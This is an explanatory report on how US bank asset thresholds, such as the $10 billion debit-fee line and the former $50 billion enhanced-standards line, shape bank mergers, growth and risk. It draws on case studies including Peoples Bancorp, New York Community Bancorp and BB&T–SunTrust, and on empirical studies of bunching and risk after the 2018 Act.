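Buying another bank can take a bank over $10 billion in assets in a single day, so the threshold affects which purchases a bank makes as well as how fast it grows. A bank just below the threshold has a reason to turn down a small purchase that would take it slightly over and wait for one large enough to cover the cost of the new regulatory requirements. Banks near $50 billion faced the same choice until 2018.

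### Why the size of the target matters

Suppose the retail bank from the earlier example has $9.5 billion in assets and can buy a bank with either $1 billion or $5 billion. Crossing $10 billion would cost it $13.7 million a year, or about $10.8 million after tax. The target's existing profit does little to offset this cost, because the buyer has to pay the target's owners for it. The buyer gains what the two banks save by combining, for example by closing one of two neighbouring branches or running a single computer system. Assume these savings, after tax and any premium in the price, come to 0.3% of the target's assets a year.

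| | $1 billion target | $5 billion target |
|---|---|---|
| Combined assets | $10.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Savings per year | $3.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Cost of crossing per year | $10.8 million | $10.8 million |
| Net result per year | –$7.8 million | +$4.2 million |

Both purchases would be worth making if there were no threshold, but because of it the bank needs a target of at least $3.6 billion to break even. The business lender in the earlier example would pay only about $2.9 million a year after tax to cross the threshold, so even the $1 billion target would just cover that cost.

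The fee cap also applies to the target's debit cards, which makes the purchase less profitable. If the target has as many cards per dollar of assets as the retail buyer, the $5 billion purchase costs another $4.7 million a year in lost fees and no longer pays. The buyer would then need a target with about $5.3 billion in assets to break even.

The $10 billion line can delay a merger without preventing it, because a bank that expects to outgrow the line anyway will bear the cost of crossing sooner or later. A bank that would otherwise reach $10 billion in two years would be $15.6 million worse off buying the $1 billion bank now than buying it then, so it should wait if the target will still be for sale. If a competitor would buy the target first, the bank has to weigh two extra years of duties, costing $21.6 million, against savings of $3 million a year. It would take more than seven years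 to come out ahead.

The costs in these examples are close to what banks have reported. In *Crossing $10 billion line*, Haslett and Khan collected several estimates of lost debit fees from banks near the line in late 2014. Bremer Financial expected to lose about $4 million a year before tax, First Midwest $7 million to $9 million a year, and Old National $2 million to $3 million a quarter. The head of United Community Banks, which crossed in 2016, put its combined lost fees and compliance costs at about $3 million a quarter, according to Bank Director's *Blowing the Lid off of M&A*. First Midwest's figure assumed no effort to make up the loss, and the other figures may have too. Even so, all of them are many times the $0.66 million a year that the bunching study implied.

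### How banks got past $10 billion

Sandler O'Neill, an investment bank, counted 44 banks that crossed $10 billion in assets between 2010 and mid-2017. Bank Director reported that only five of them did so without a merger. Seventeen made one relatively large purchase, 13 made a series of smaller ones, and nine sold themselves to a bigger bank.

The 17 large purchases fit the calculation well, but the 13 banks that crossed through smaller ones fit it less well. Some of those banks may have had few debit cards, or may have planned further purchases soon after, which would spread the cost of crossing over several deals. United Community's chief executive, Jimmy Tallent, said that crossing the line had made him more interested in deals.

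Park National, an Ohio bank with $9.9 billion in assets, agreed to buy a Tennessee bank with $2.5 billion, which would take it well past the $10 billion line. Before the deal, an analyst told S&P Global that Park National was talking to four or five possible targets, probably with between $2 billion and $5 billion each. According to American Banker's *Ohio community bank makes deal to top $10B, enter Tennessee*, the purchase removed the risk that Park National would slip over the line through ordinary growth. It also connected the bank's branches in the Carolinas to those in Kentucky and Ohio, so the line was only part of the reason for the deal.

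Not every banker accepts the case for a big purchase. Kevin Riley, then finance chief of First Interstate, a Montana bank with $8.5 billion in assets, told Haslett and Khan that a huge acquisition carries its own risks, especially for a buyer unprepared for the scrutiny above $10 billion. He expected his bank to lose about $5 million a year after tax to the fee cap. A $5 billion purchase that goes wrong can easily cost more than several years of lost fees. If losses on the target's loans were two percentage points higher than the buyer expected, the extra loss would be $100 million before tax, or more than seven years of the retail bank's crossing costs.

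### Three deals in 2026

Peoples Bancorp, another Ohio bank, made both kinds of purchase within six months. In April 2026, when it had $9.6 billion in assets, it agreed to buy Citizens Bank of Kentucky, which had $686 million. Their combined assets would have exceeded the $10 billion threshold. Banking Dive reported that Peoples planned to stay below it by selling all of Citizens' securities and about $300 million of its own, then using the money to repay borrowings.

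Peoples' chief executive, Tyler Wilcox, said that Citizens' deposits and easily sold assets would help the company keep "the flexibility to remain under $10 billion in assets." But Peoples also told investors that it had prepared for years and was ready to cross that threshold, and that the purchase did not change when it expected to cross through its own growth.

On 30 September, Peoples Bancorp (2026) and Capital Bancorp, a Maryland company, announced a merger that would take Peoples well past $10 billion in assets. Reosti (2026), in *Ohio bank makes deal to blow past $10 billion-asset mark*, put the combined bank at $14 billion, so Capital accounts for roughly $4 billion. That is close to the break-even size in the example, although Peoples' costs and savings may be quite different.

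The Citizens purchase closed on 30 October. Figures in secwatch.observer's *Peoples Bancorp closes Citizens National acquisition* (2026) put the two banks' combined assets at about $10.3 billion a month earlier, so Peoples had to shed at least $350 million or so by 31 December to stay exempt from the fee cap. Although Peoples is preparing to cross the line anyway, selling the securities could give it another year of uncapped fees. The cap will apply from July 2027 if Peoples ends 2026 above $10 billion, but from July 2028 if it ends the year below that and completes the Capital purchase in 2027.

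Such sales can themselves cost money. Peoples sold $58.5 million of securities in the third quarter at a loss of $4.5 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Peoples Bancorp Q3 2026 net income $32.6M, EPS $0.91 vs $0.83* (2026). The company may have had other reasons for that sale. Much of such a loss also comes from a fall in the securities' value before the sale, so not all of it is a cost of avoiding the line.

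Peoples' shares fell 5.1% on the morning of the Capital announcement, but the drop is weak evidence of the cost of crossing $10 billion. Peoples is paying the $728 million price entirely in new shares, and as StockStory's *Why Peoples Bancorp (PEBO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) pointed out, investors routinely sell a buyer's shares when it issues more of them.

In the third deal, HBT Financial, an Illinois company, agreed in August to buy Tri-County Financial Group for $204.6 million, five months after completing its previous purchase in the state. Kline (2026), in *Illinois bank approaches $10B-asset mark with latest deal*, presented the deal as a step towards the threshold. The combined bank will have about $8.3 billion in assets, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *HBT Financial Buys Tri-County Financial Group in $204.6M Deal* (2026). If it grew at 7.7% a year, the average rate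 in the bunching study, it would reach $10 billion in about two and a half years.

HBT expects to complete the purchase on or after 1 January 2027, according to a company filing reported in secwatch.observer's *HBT Financial wins all regulatory approvals for Tri-County Financial merger* (2026). A bank with $8.3 billion in assets would be exempt from the fee cap in either year, so this looks like an ordinary purchase of a neighbouring bank rather than an attempt to avoid the year-end test. HBT's next purchase could be harder to judge, because a target with $1.7 billion in assets would bring it to the $10 billion threshold.

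Some banks plan around the year-end date. Michael Scudder of First Midwest told Haslett and Khan that his bank would time an acquisition to avoid crossing the threshold just before year-end if it could, but would not give up a good purchase for that reason.

### New York Community Bancorp at $50 billion

The best-known case of a bank waiting below a threshold is New York Community Bancorp, which kept its assets around $49 billion for several years to stay under the $50 billion line. Its assets briefly passed $50 billion at the end of 2015, but Melican and Aitizaz (2021), writing for S&P Global, noted that its four-quarter average stayed below that level, so the heavier duties never began.

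In 2016 company officials estimated that crossing the line would cost $26 million, or 5 cents a share. If that is a yearly amount, as the per-share figure suggests, it is about 30 times the cost that the bunching study implies for the $50 billion duties. The estimate calls for some caution because the company wanted Congress to raise the line. Still, the gap is very large, and a bank weighing an actual merger had good reason to work out the cost carefully.

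That merger was with Astoria Financial, which had $15 billion in assets. Savings of 0.3% of Astoria's assets, the rate in the earlier example, would have come to $45 million a year, well above the $26 million. Buying a bank of that size was therefore a sensible way to cross $50 billion. The deal failed anyway, though the cost of the new duties doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Collyn Gilbert, a bank analyst, told Bank Director that regulators were worried about how much of the company's lending was for commercial property. Another concern was that the liquidity rules above $50 billion would make the company hold more low-yielding securities and perhaps cut its dividend.

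In 2017 Thomas Cangemi, then the finance chief, said the company would be "very active on growing our balance sheet" if Congress raised the threshold. Congress raised it in 2018, and the company passed $50 billion in the same quarter. That timing is strong evidence that the threshold had been limiting its growth. The company then grew modestly, to $57.7 billion almost three years later. Its agreement to buy Flagstar Bancorp would add far more, bringing the total to about $87 billion, and Cangemi, by then chief executive, talked of reaching $100 billion.

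New York Community Bancorp crossed the $100 billion threshold in March 2023 by taking over much of Signature Bank, which had just failed. In January 2024 the company reported a quarterly loss, set aside $552 million for bad loans and cut its dividend from 17 cents a share to 5 cents. Its share price fell sharply, and in March a group of investors invested about $1 billion in the company.

The company attributed part of this to crossing the $100 billion threshold, saying it was building up capital and cash to meet the stricter rules for banks of that size. That explains the lower dividend and some of the lost income, the same effects it had worried about at $50 billion in 2016. However, most of the loans it wrote off that quarter came from two borrowers, one with a loan on co-operative apartments and the other with a loan on an office building. Closer supervision may lead a bank to recognise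 such losses sooner, but it doesn't cause borrowers to default. In hindsight, the regulators' earlier concern about commercial property looks better founded than the company's concern about the threshold.

### What research on mergers can tell

*U.S. bank M&As in the post-Dodd-Frank Act era* (Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis, 2019) studied 640 completed mergers between listed American banks announced from 1990 to 2014. It measured how far the two banks' shares rose or fell in the three days around the announcement, after accounting for the overall market's movement. If investors expect the merged bank to be worth more than the two separate ones, the banks' combined value should rise.

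For mergers that produced a bank with less than $10 billion in assets, the combined gain averaged about 1.6% before the Dodd-Frank Act and 3.44% after it. The later gain was worth about $23 million for an average merger. Larger mergers showed no comparable improvement. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the banks' size, location and method of payment. They found nothing similar when they repeated the analysis with an earlier, made-up date for the Act or with mergers outside the United States.

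The researchers attribute the increase to the Act's higher compliance costs for small banks, which two small banks can share by merging. Consistent with this, the merged small banks became more profitable and spent relatively less on staff. Investors may also have hoped for higher loan rates in places where two competitors became one, which would benefit shareholders at borrowers' expense.

This is decent evidence that the Act made small-bank mergers more attractive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the $10 billion line. The study counts a merger of two $500 million banks as small, although neither bank is near the line. It counts a merger that takes a bank from $9.5 billion to $14.5 billion as a larger deal, so the mergers that cross the line are in the comparison group. The study also had only 55 small deals after the Act and left out purchases of unlisted banks.

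Bindal, Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *Bank regulatory size thresholds, merger and acquisition behavior, and small business lending*, study the thresholds more directly and consider both their direct and indirect effects. Indirect effects matter because a threshold can affect banks far below it. If banks with $9.5 billion in assets stop buying $1 billion banks, the owners of those smaller banks lose some of their most likely buyers, and the smaller banks' business borrowers may end up with a different lender.

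Comparing mergers near the thresholds with mergers well away from them can help show whether the thresholds changed which banks bought which. It is harder to tell whether the thresholds caused any later change in small-business lending, because a bank that crosses one by acquisition grows, moves into new places and takes on the target's customers all at once, and each of these can change its lending.

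Minton found that small-business lending fell after purchases by large out-of-state banks, mainly because these buyers chose targets that already did less of it. Small buyers and in-state buyers preferred banks with strong ties to local firms. If the $10 billion line leads banks to make one big purchase in another state instead of several small local ones, it could affect small firms even if the total amount of merging stays the same.

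### Do the lines speed up consolidation?

Some critics say the thresholds push banks to merge. Bert Ely, a banking consultant, argued this about the $50 billion line in *Big banks, medium banks and why the distinction really matters*, published in The Hill. At the end of 2016, two banks had $49 billion in assets and the next bank above them had $63 billion. Between 2012 and 2016, the number of banks with $50 billion to $100 billion fell from 12 to seven, while the number with $100 billion to $250 billion rose from 12 to 22. Ely attributed these changes to banks making big mergers to spread the cost of the duties imposed at $50 billion.

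The gap between $49 billion and $63 billion is good evidence that banks avoided the line. The other counts are much weaker evidence of mergers. A bank can grow from $90 billion to $110 billion without buying another bank, and the figures include American subsidiaries of foreign banks, some of which had to reorganise under a single US holding company in 2016. Acquisitions that took a bank across $50 billion also appear to have been rare in the seven years after the Act. Bank Director reported in 2017 that there had been none, although the lender CIT had crossed the line in 2015 by buying OneWest Bank.

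The lines can also discourage mergers. An article from the Kansas City Fed suggests that the prospect of stricter requirements may have slowed banks' growth in this way. In the example at the start of this section, the line rules out the $1 billion purchase but makes the $5 billion one more appealing than crossing alone. Tallent thought a higher line would give his bank less reason to look for deals, while observers told Bank Director that raising the $10 billion line might leave the number of mergers about the same.

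American banks were also merging rapidly long before 2010. The sample in Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis averages about 27 mergers of listed banks a year before the Act and 19 a year after it. The drop doesn't mean the Act reduced mergers, because the later years followed a financial crisis and there were fewer banks left to merge. But the higher rate before the Act makes it hard to treat the thresholds as the main cause of consolidation.

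Interest rates probably have a larger effect from year to year. When rates rise, a bank's older bonds and fixed-rate loans lose market value. A buyer has to record the target's assets at their current value, so a purchase can use up the buyer's capital. Advisor Perspectives (2025) described how the rate increases of the early 2020s made mergers less feasible for this reason. Regulators' attitudes also mattered. Some banks waited more than a year for approval under the Biden administration. The Trump administration's regulators were much friendlier to mergers and approved Capital One's purchase of Discover in April 2025.

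Banks also merge to share the cost of technology and to make larger loans. After First Horizon merged with IberiaBank, its chief executive told investors that the combined bank could afford to invest more in infrastructure and products. The head of Webster Financial said that the bank, with about $30 billion in assets, often had to turn down good loans to longstanding customers because the loans were too large. Executives have an interest in giving attractive reasons for a merger, but these advantages would exist even without the asset thresholds.

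Compliance costs probably cause some mergers among much smaller banks. In a 2014 survey by Peirce and colleagues, which Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis cite, more than a quarter of 200 small banks were considering a merger because of Dodd-Frank's costs. But a $500 million bank can't escape those costs by staying under $10 billion, so the survey is evidence about regulation in general, not about the asset thresholds.

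The thresholds probably changed the timing and size of mergers by the few banks near them but had little effect on how quickly the industry as a whole consolidated. First Horizon, Webster and New York Community all agreed to big purchases in the three years after Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in 2018. If that threshold had been an important cause of large mergers, one would expect fewer of them after the change.

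## The 2018 increase in the $50 billion line and how banks responded

President Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (the 2018 Act) on 24 May 2018. It immediately exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets from most of the extra requirements they had faced. Several banks that had stayed below $50 billion then grew past it, at least partly in response to the change. Weaker evidence suggests that banks have also begun to cluster below $100 billion, where the heavier requirements now start.

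### What changed and when

Section 401 of U.S. Congress' *115th Congress Public Law 174* raised the line for enhanced prudential standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in two steps. Holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets were exempt immediately. Those with $100 billion to $250 billion had to wait 18 months, until November 2019, unless the Fed exempted them sooner.

Even after that, the Fed could apply any of the standards to a company with $100 billion or more in assets. It first had to find that the standard would protect either the financial system or the company, and to consider the company's riskiness and complexity as well as its size. Congress also told the Fed to keep running "periodic" stress tests on these companies, though not necessarily every year.

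Few banks gained immediately from the first step. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* lists 38 companies in the enhanced regime as of September 2017, only five of which had less than $100 billion in assets: Discover, BBVA Compass, Comerica, Zions and CIT. CIT had shrunk to $49 billion but was still covered because it had not yet been below the line for four quarters. Another 20 companies had between $100 billion and $250 billion. Banks still waiting below $50 billion also gained, since they could now grow past that line without taking on the regime's duties.

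Congress raised the thresholds for the risk committee and the company-run stress test above $10 billion but left those for the debit fee cap and CFPB supervision unchanged. On the day of signing, *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted* (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018) summarised the law's new exemptions for banks below $10 billion. These banks no longer had to follow the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading for a bank's own profit, if they did little trading. They could also replace the usual capital rules with one simpler ratio if they held enough capital, and they got easier terms for mortgages they made and kept.

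A bank loses these exemptions when it crosses $10 billion, so the Act removed some costs of crossing but added others. That may be one reason the bunching study still found a cost at $10 billion after 2018.

Congress gave immediate relief from stress tests to holding companies but not to the banks they owned. A holding company with $12 billion in assets could therefore stop its own test in May 2018, while its bank remained subject to the requirement until November 2019. Arnold & Porter assumed in *Passage of the Economic Growth Act Modifies the Dodd-Frank Act* (2018) that this was a mistake.

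### The case for raising the line

By 2017 the main regulators were no longer defending the $50 billion threshold. At a Senate hearing that June, every regulator who testified thought it appropriate to change the threshold, according to *SBC Hearing on Fostering Economic Growth with Regulators* (2017), a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA. Adriance's *Yellen Floats Possible Regulatory Changes in Senate Testimony* reports that Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, told senators a month later that the Fed would not oppose a higher threshold and might accept a test based on something other than size.

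There was much less agreement on $250 billion. The American Bankers Association (2018) listed Yellen, Daniel Tarullo and Jerome Powell, Yellen's successor, as supporters of a higher threshold, and noted that Barney Frank had called $50 billion a "mistake". It conceded that not all of them had supported raising it to $250 billion. Tarullo had earlier suggested $100 billion, and Frank $125 billion.

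Bankers argued that the line was holding back growth. Charles Tuggle, the general counsel of First Horizon, a Tennessee bank that expected to reach $40 billion soon, told a House subcommittee that the threshold was arbitrary and would greatly increase expenses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Midsize Bank Exec Discusses SIFI Designation Reform at House Hearing* (2017). Tuggle spoke for the bankers' association and had an interest in the outcome, but the bunching below $50 billion and New York Community's years of waiting there show that the line did hold back at least some banks.

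Supporters could also point to the fixed costs that burden banks just above a line the most. If those banks posed no danger to the financial system, sparing them these costs would save a lot of money and add little risk.

In the Senate, the bill's main sponsor, Mike Crapo, relied mostly on examples of lenders far below the $50 billion line. In the Congressional Record's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018), he describes an Idaho bank with just over $1 billion in assets that stopped making consumer mortgages, and a credit union that stopped making mortgages altogether. Both blamed mortgage rules and the cost of complying with them. These examples supported the parts of the Act meant for small lenders, but raising the $50 billion line would not have helped either institution.

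### The case against

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, answered that $50 billion was only where the Fed's analysis began. The Fed could already treat a $60 billion bank more lightly than a $600 billion one, and it did so. In 2017, for example, it stopped judging the quality of capital planning at simpler banks with less than $250 billion in assets and reviewed only their quantitative results.

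This is a fair reply to the claim that the old rules were identical for every bank above the line, but it is weaker against the complaint about growth, because stress tests, capital plans and living wills all still started at $50 billion. Even after any easing by the Fed, New York Community thought the remaining requirements were expensive enough to avoid.

Other opponents thought that banks below $250 billion could be dangerous. A speech in Congress, reprinted in Vote Smart's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, quoted former Fed chair Paul Volcker, who pointed out that Countrywide, National City and GMAC were all below that size. Each had needed billions of dollars in official help during the financial crisis, either for itself or for its buyer. The speech also quoted Phil Angelides, who had led the official inquiry into the crisis, warning that the bill would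 substantially reduce oversight of 25 of the 38 largest banks. That number matches the total of the five and 20 companies on the 2017 list.

Senator Sherrod Brown also objected to the wording. The bill replaced stress tests at fixed intervals with "periodic" ones, without defining the word. It also changed Dodd-Frank's provision that the Fed "may" adjust its standards to each bank's circumstances to "shall". Gary Gensler, a former head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, warned that this change could lead banks to lobby and sue for their own rules.

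The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected section 401 to add $114 million to the deficit, partly from lost fee income and partly from a slightly higher chance that a large bank would fail. The estimate is small because the office multiplied a very large loss by a small change in probability, so it is a poor guide to how bad a failure would be.

The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31 and the House passed it 258 to 159, with support from 16 Democratic senators and 33 House Democrats.

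The law's supporters then disagreed about what it did. A summary from the office of Sen. Warner, a Democratic sponsor, described the law as raising the line from $50 billion to $100 billion, with stress tests for all banks above $100 billion and adjustable rules for those up to $250 billion. But in August 2018, six Republican senators complained to Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, that the Fed intended to keep applying the standards widely to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. According to ABA Banking Journal (2018), they argued that the Fed's own data showed companies below $250 billion were not systemic.

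The text allows both readings, since a bank with $150 billion in assets is exempt unless the Fed decides otherwise. Congress itself had exempted banks below $100 billion, but it left the decision on the 20 companies above them to the Fed.

### The four categories

The Fed and the other regulators responded with the 2019 tailoring rule, which took effect on 31 December 2019. Requirements now increase in several steps. The table lists the main requirements added at each step, as *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* describes them.

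| Category | Main way in | What is added |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion in assets | Fed-run stress test every two years, liquidity requirements |
| III | $250 billion in assets | Fed-run test every year, company-run test every two years, supplementary leverage ratio, countercyclical buffer, tighter liquidity rules |
| II | $700 billion in assets | Company-run test every year, stricter liquidity rules, gains and losses on certain securities count in capital |
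| I | Global importance, whatever the size | Extra capital, a higher leverage requirement, and debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails |

The supplementary leverage ratio requires a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital against its assets and off-balance-sheet commitments, however safe they are. The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that regulators can require when they think lending has become unusually risky. It has cost banks little so far because American regulators have never activated it.

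The change at $700 billion affects whether a fall in bond prices reduces a bank's regulatory capital. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of bonds that it may sell before they mature, and their market value drops by 5%. A Category II bank must subtract the $5 billion loss from its regulatory capital (ignoring tax). A bank in Category III or IV can choose to leave the loss out until it sells the bonds.

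A bank with at least $100 billion in assets can also fall into one of the two middle categories by reaching $75 billion on a risk measure. Cross-border activity at that level puts it in Category II, while nonbank assets, short-term market funding or off-balance-sheet exposure puts it in Category III. When the Fed proposed the rule, Northern Trust had only about $130 billion in assets but belonged in Category II because of its business abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. No bank was then in Category II because of its size. The proposal also covered Charles Schwab, one of the thrift companies that the old regime had mostly left out.

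Zions got rid of its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape the enhanced standards. The "Hotel California" provision required it to get permission from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which agreed that Zions posed no significant threat. With $66 billion in assets, Zions would have been exempt under the 2018 Act anyway.

### Reading the curves

Replacing one large increase in requirements with several smaller ones should reduce bunching at the old threshold and create some at the new ones. In their Cleveland Fed commentary, Jan-Peter Siedlarek and Isabella Wang looked for both effects in quarterly reports from 2016 to 2023. They treated 2016 to 2019 as the old regime and 2020 to 2023 as the new one.

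Their evidence of bunching comes from cumulative curves. The first covers every report from a bank with between $40 billion and $60 billion in assets. At each size, the curve shows the percentage of those reports at or below that size, so it climbs from 0% at $40 billion to 100% at $60 billion. If bank sizes were evenly spread, the curve would be a straight line passing 50% at $50 billion. The actual curve is steep where many banks have similar sizes and flat where few do, so bunching appears as a steep climb just before a threshold.

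Before 2020, about 75% of the reports were below $50 billion, compared with the 55% or so that the power law from the bunching study would predict. From 2020, the cumulative curve rose more gently and a smaller share of the reports was below $50 billion, as one would expect once the threshold no longer mattered.

The second curve, which covers $80 billion to $120 billion, was nearly straight before 2020. Afterwards it rose sharply around $90 billion and stayed above the old curve until past $100 billion, so a larger share of banks had stopped short of the new threshold.

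The two curves differ much less around $250 billion. Almost three-quarters of the reports were already below that size before 2020, and the later curve is only somewhat steeper. Siedlarek and Wang think the effect is weaker there because a bank that crosses $250 billion mostly faces tougher versions of rules it already follows, while a bank that crosses $100 billion becomes subject to the Fed's stress tests and the liquidity requirements for the first time.

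Another possible reason is that banks were avoiding $250 billion in both periods. Regulators had used that size for stricter capital and liquidity rules long before 2020, as the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC explained when they issued the tailoring rule, although Siedlarek and Wang treat the threshold as new. The tailoring rule even made crossing easier in one respect, because banks with between $250 billion and $700 billion no longer had to count most gains and losses on unsold securities.

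### How firm the new bunching is

Very few banks could account for the cluster below $100 billion because each bank is counted again every quarter, as in the bunching study. Siedlarek and Wang compare the curves by eye and report no statistical test.

First Horizon, one of the banks in that range in March 2021, shows how hard it is to tell avoidance from coincidence. Melican and Aitizaz reported that it had $87.5 billion in assets, up 85% in a year because of its merger with IberiaBank. That implies about $47 billion a year earlier, just under the old $50 billion line. Its new size depended mainly on IberiaBank's size, and a bank that has just completed a large merger may have good reasons to pause its growth that are unrelated to the threshold.

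The other was Synchrony, a card lender with $95.9 billion in assets. It had passed $100 billion in the third quarter of 2018 and then dropped back, which could suggest that it was avoiding the threshold. But its finance chief, Brian Wenzel, said it had prepared for stress tests when it separated from General Electric and still ran the whole process, though it received no result from the Fed. If so, Synchrony had already paid much of the cost of crossing $100 billion and had less to gain from staying below.

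Banks avoiding the new line would produce a cluster like this, and the cost of the duties that apply at $100 billion makes that explanation plausible. Confirming it would require a study that followed each bank's growth from quarter to quarter.

### Counting the banks that crossed

Siedlarek and Wang also counted how often banks grew past each line, relative to the number of banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

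| Line | Bunching below it from 2020 | Upward crossings |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Less | Roughly twice as frequent from 2020 |
| $100 billion | More, mainly around $90 billion | 4 before 2020, 5 from 2020 |
| $250 billion | Slightly more | 2 before 2020, 4 from 2020 |

Banks still grew past the new $100 billion and $250 billion lines, but far too few did so to show whether the lines made crossing less or more common. The six crossings of $250 billion were split two and four between the periods. If the chance of crossing had been the same in both periods, a split at least that uneven would still have happened more than two-thirds of the time. Even if no bank had crossed $100 billion from 2020 on, the resulting split of four and zero would have happened by chance about one time in eight.

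The similar numbers at $100 billion therefore don't show that the new line had no effect. Banks were growing unusually fast after 2020, so without the line there might have been eight or ten crossings instead of five. Siedlarek and Wang don't claim that the line had no effect, and they warn against firm conclusions at both sizes. They did not analyze crossings at $700 billion because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets at any time from 2020 to 2023.

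The doubling of crossings at $50 billion is more informative, but it understates the effect of the 2018 Act. Banks of that size were exempt from May 2018, yet the "before" period ran for another year and a half. That period therefore includes crossings made under the new rules, such as New York Community's.

### Pandemic deposits and inflation

Two other causes could instead make the Act's effect look larger than it was. In 2020 and 2021 the government sent large relief payments to households and businesses, and much of the money ended up in bank accounts. From 2021 high inflation also raised the dollar value of loans and deposits. Either could push a bank over a fixed line even if its plans had not changed.

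Siedlarek and Wang divide the number of crossings by the number of banks above $10 billion. This adjusts for an increase in the number of large banks, but not for faster growth. If every bank suddenly grows by 20%, more will cross $50 billion, and more will also cross $30 billion or $40 billion, where no duties changed. The increase at those sizes would give a good idea of how much to subtract from the increase at $50 billion, but the commentary doesn't make this comparison.

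The same difficulty affects the count by Melican and Aitizaz, who found 39 banks with more than $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017 and 52 in March 2021. Inflation can explain little of that increase, because it had only begun to rise by then. Pandemic deposits could explain much of it, and so could ordinary growth. Any bank that had more than about $39 billion at the end of 2017 and grew 7.7% a year, the average in the bunching study, would have reached $50 billion by March 2021.

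The best evidence that the 2018 Act had an effect is the timing of New York Community's crossing of the $50 billion line and the fall in the bunching study's cost estimate at that line. Both came before the pandemic, so neither can be due to relief payments or the later inflation.

Mergers add to this evidence, because buying a $30 billion competitor is a deliberate decision. First Horizon, whose lawyer had complained about the line in 2017, crossed it in a single deal. Webster and Sterling were each well below $50 billion, and their merger was set to create a bank with $63 billion in assets. Under the old rules, both merged banks would have faced the full set of duties. The banks had other reasons to merge, so the higher line may have made these deals easier without being their main cause.

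SVB Financial, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank (which failed in 2023), did not wait for Congress to raise the line. It had passed $50 billion by September 2017 and was on course to enter the enhanced regime. The Act probably accounts for some of the 13 additional banks above $50 billion, but nobody has worked out how many.

### BB&T and SunTrust

In February 2019 two southern banks, BB&T and SunTrust, announced a $28 billion merger, the largest between American banks since the financial crisis. The Intercept's *Elizabeth Warren Was Right* (2019) called the merger a direct result of the Trump administration's policies and the 2018 Act. Senator Warren had warned in April 2018 that the bill would cause consolidation. Lawyers who did not object to the Act, including Woodall and colleagues and the firm Arnold & Porter, also expected more mergers.

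The higher line alone is a poor explanation for the merger of BB&T and SunTrust. Each bank had a little over $200 billion in assets in 2017, so both were already far above $50 billion. Under the 2018 Act, they could expect lighter rules if they stayed below $250 billion. They gave up part of that relief by merging into a bank with $442 billion.

The Intercept argued that the change from "may" to "shall" had allowed the Fed to lighten the rules for banks above $250 billion as well. The Fed had proposed doing so in October 2018, four months before the announcement, so the two banks surely knew that crossing $250 billion was about to become less burdensome.

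But the two banks expected the merger to cut their costs by $1.6 billion, mostly through fewer branches and staff. New York Community had put the cost of crossing $50 billion at $26 million. Even if crossing $250 billion under the old rules had cost ten times as much, that would have been only about a sixth of the savings. The Intercept also mentioned that the 2017 tax cut had left both banks with more money to spend and that regulators had become friendlier to mergers. The lighter rules probably made the deal a little more attractive, but the banks would have had good reason to merge without them.

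## Whether the higher line let more risk through

When Congress raised the $50 billion line in 2018, it released a group of banks from duties meant to keep them safe. A study from the University of St Andrews found that, at least up to early 2020, those banks then took more risk than smaller banks whose rules changed less. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic failed within eight weeks of each other, but the higher line changed the rules much more for SVB than for the other two.

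### Risk at the released banks

*Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 20 holding companies with assets of $50 billion to $250 billion against 71 with assets of $10 billion to $50 billion. It used difference-in-differences on quarterly reports from the start of 2015 to March 2020.

The main measure was growth in risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight. After the 2018 Act, quarterly growth at the larger banks rose by about two percentage points relative to the smaller ones, or about 8 percentage points a year. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points a year.

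| Measure | Change at the larger banks, relative to the smaller | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in risk-weighted assets, per quarter | +1.95 points | 2.5% |
| Share-price loss on the stock market's worst days | +0.15 points | 2.6% |
| Profit as a share of equity, per quarter | +0.24 points | 2.3% |
| Data processing, auditing and consulting, as a share of operating expenses | –0.85 points | 5.8% |

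The share-price figure, the study's measure of systemic risk, averages a bank's losses on the worst tenth of trading days in each quarter, on the theory that a bank whose shares fall hard along with everyone else's would add more to a crisis. The study's measure of compliance costs, in the last row, fell by about 15%. It leaves out salaries and the income a bank loses by holding extra government bonds.

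The 8% could be mostly growth, since risk-weighted assets also rise when a bank makes more ordinary loans, and letting banks grow was one of the purposes of the Act. However, assets with a 100% risk weight, such as most business loans, grew 3.3 points a quarter faster, while the increases in two safer groups were less than half as large and could be due to chance. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets also fell by about 1.4% a quarter relative to the smaller banks. Together with the main estimate, this implies that the larger banks' capital grew slightly faster than before, but not fast enough to keep up with their risk-weighted assets.

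The timing is a bigger problem. Most of the larger banks had more than $100 billion in assets, so they got most of their relief only at the end of 2019, one quarter before the study period ended. Chronopoulos and colleagues reply that banks act on the rules they expect. That is reasonable, but it makes the Act's effect harder to separate from anything else that changed for large banks in 2018.

The Act also affected the smaller banks used for comparison, by ending their company-run stress tests and letting them grow past $50 billion. If they also took more risk as a result, the study understates the effect. But leaving out banks with $35 billion to $50 billion in assets, which had the most to gain from the higher threshold, hardly changed the estimate.

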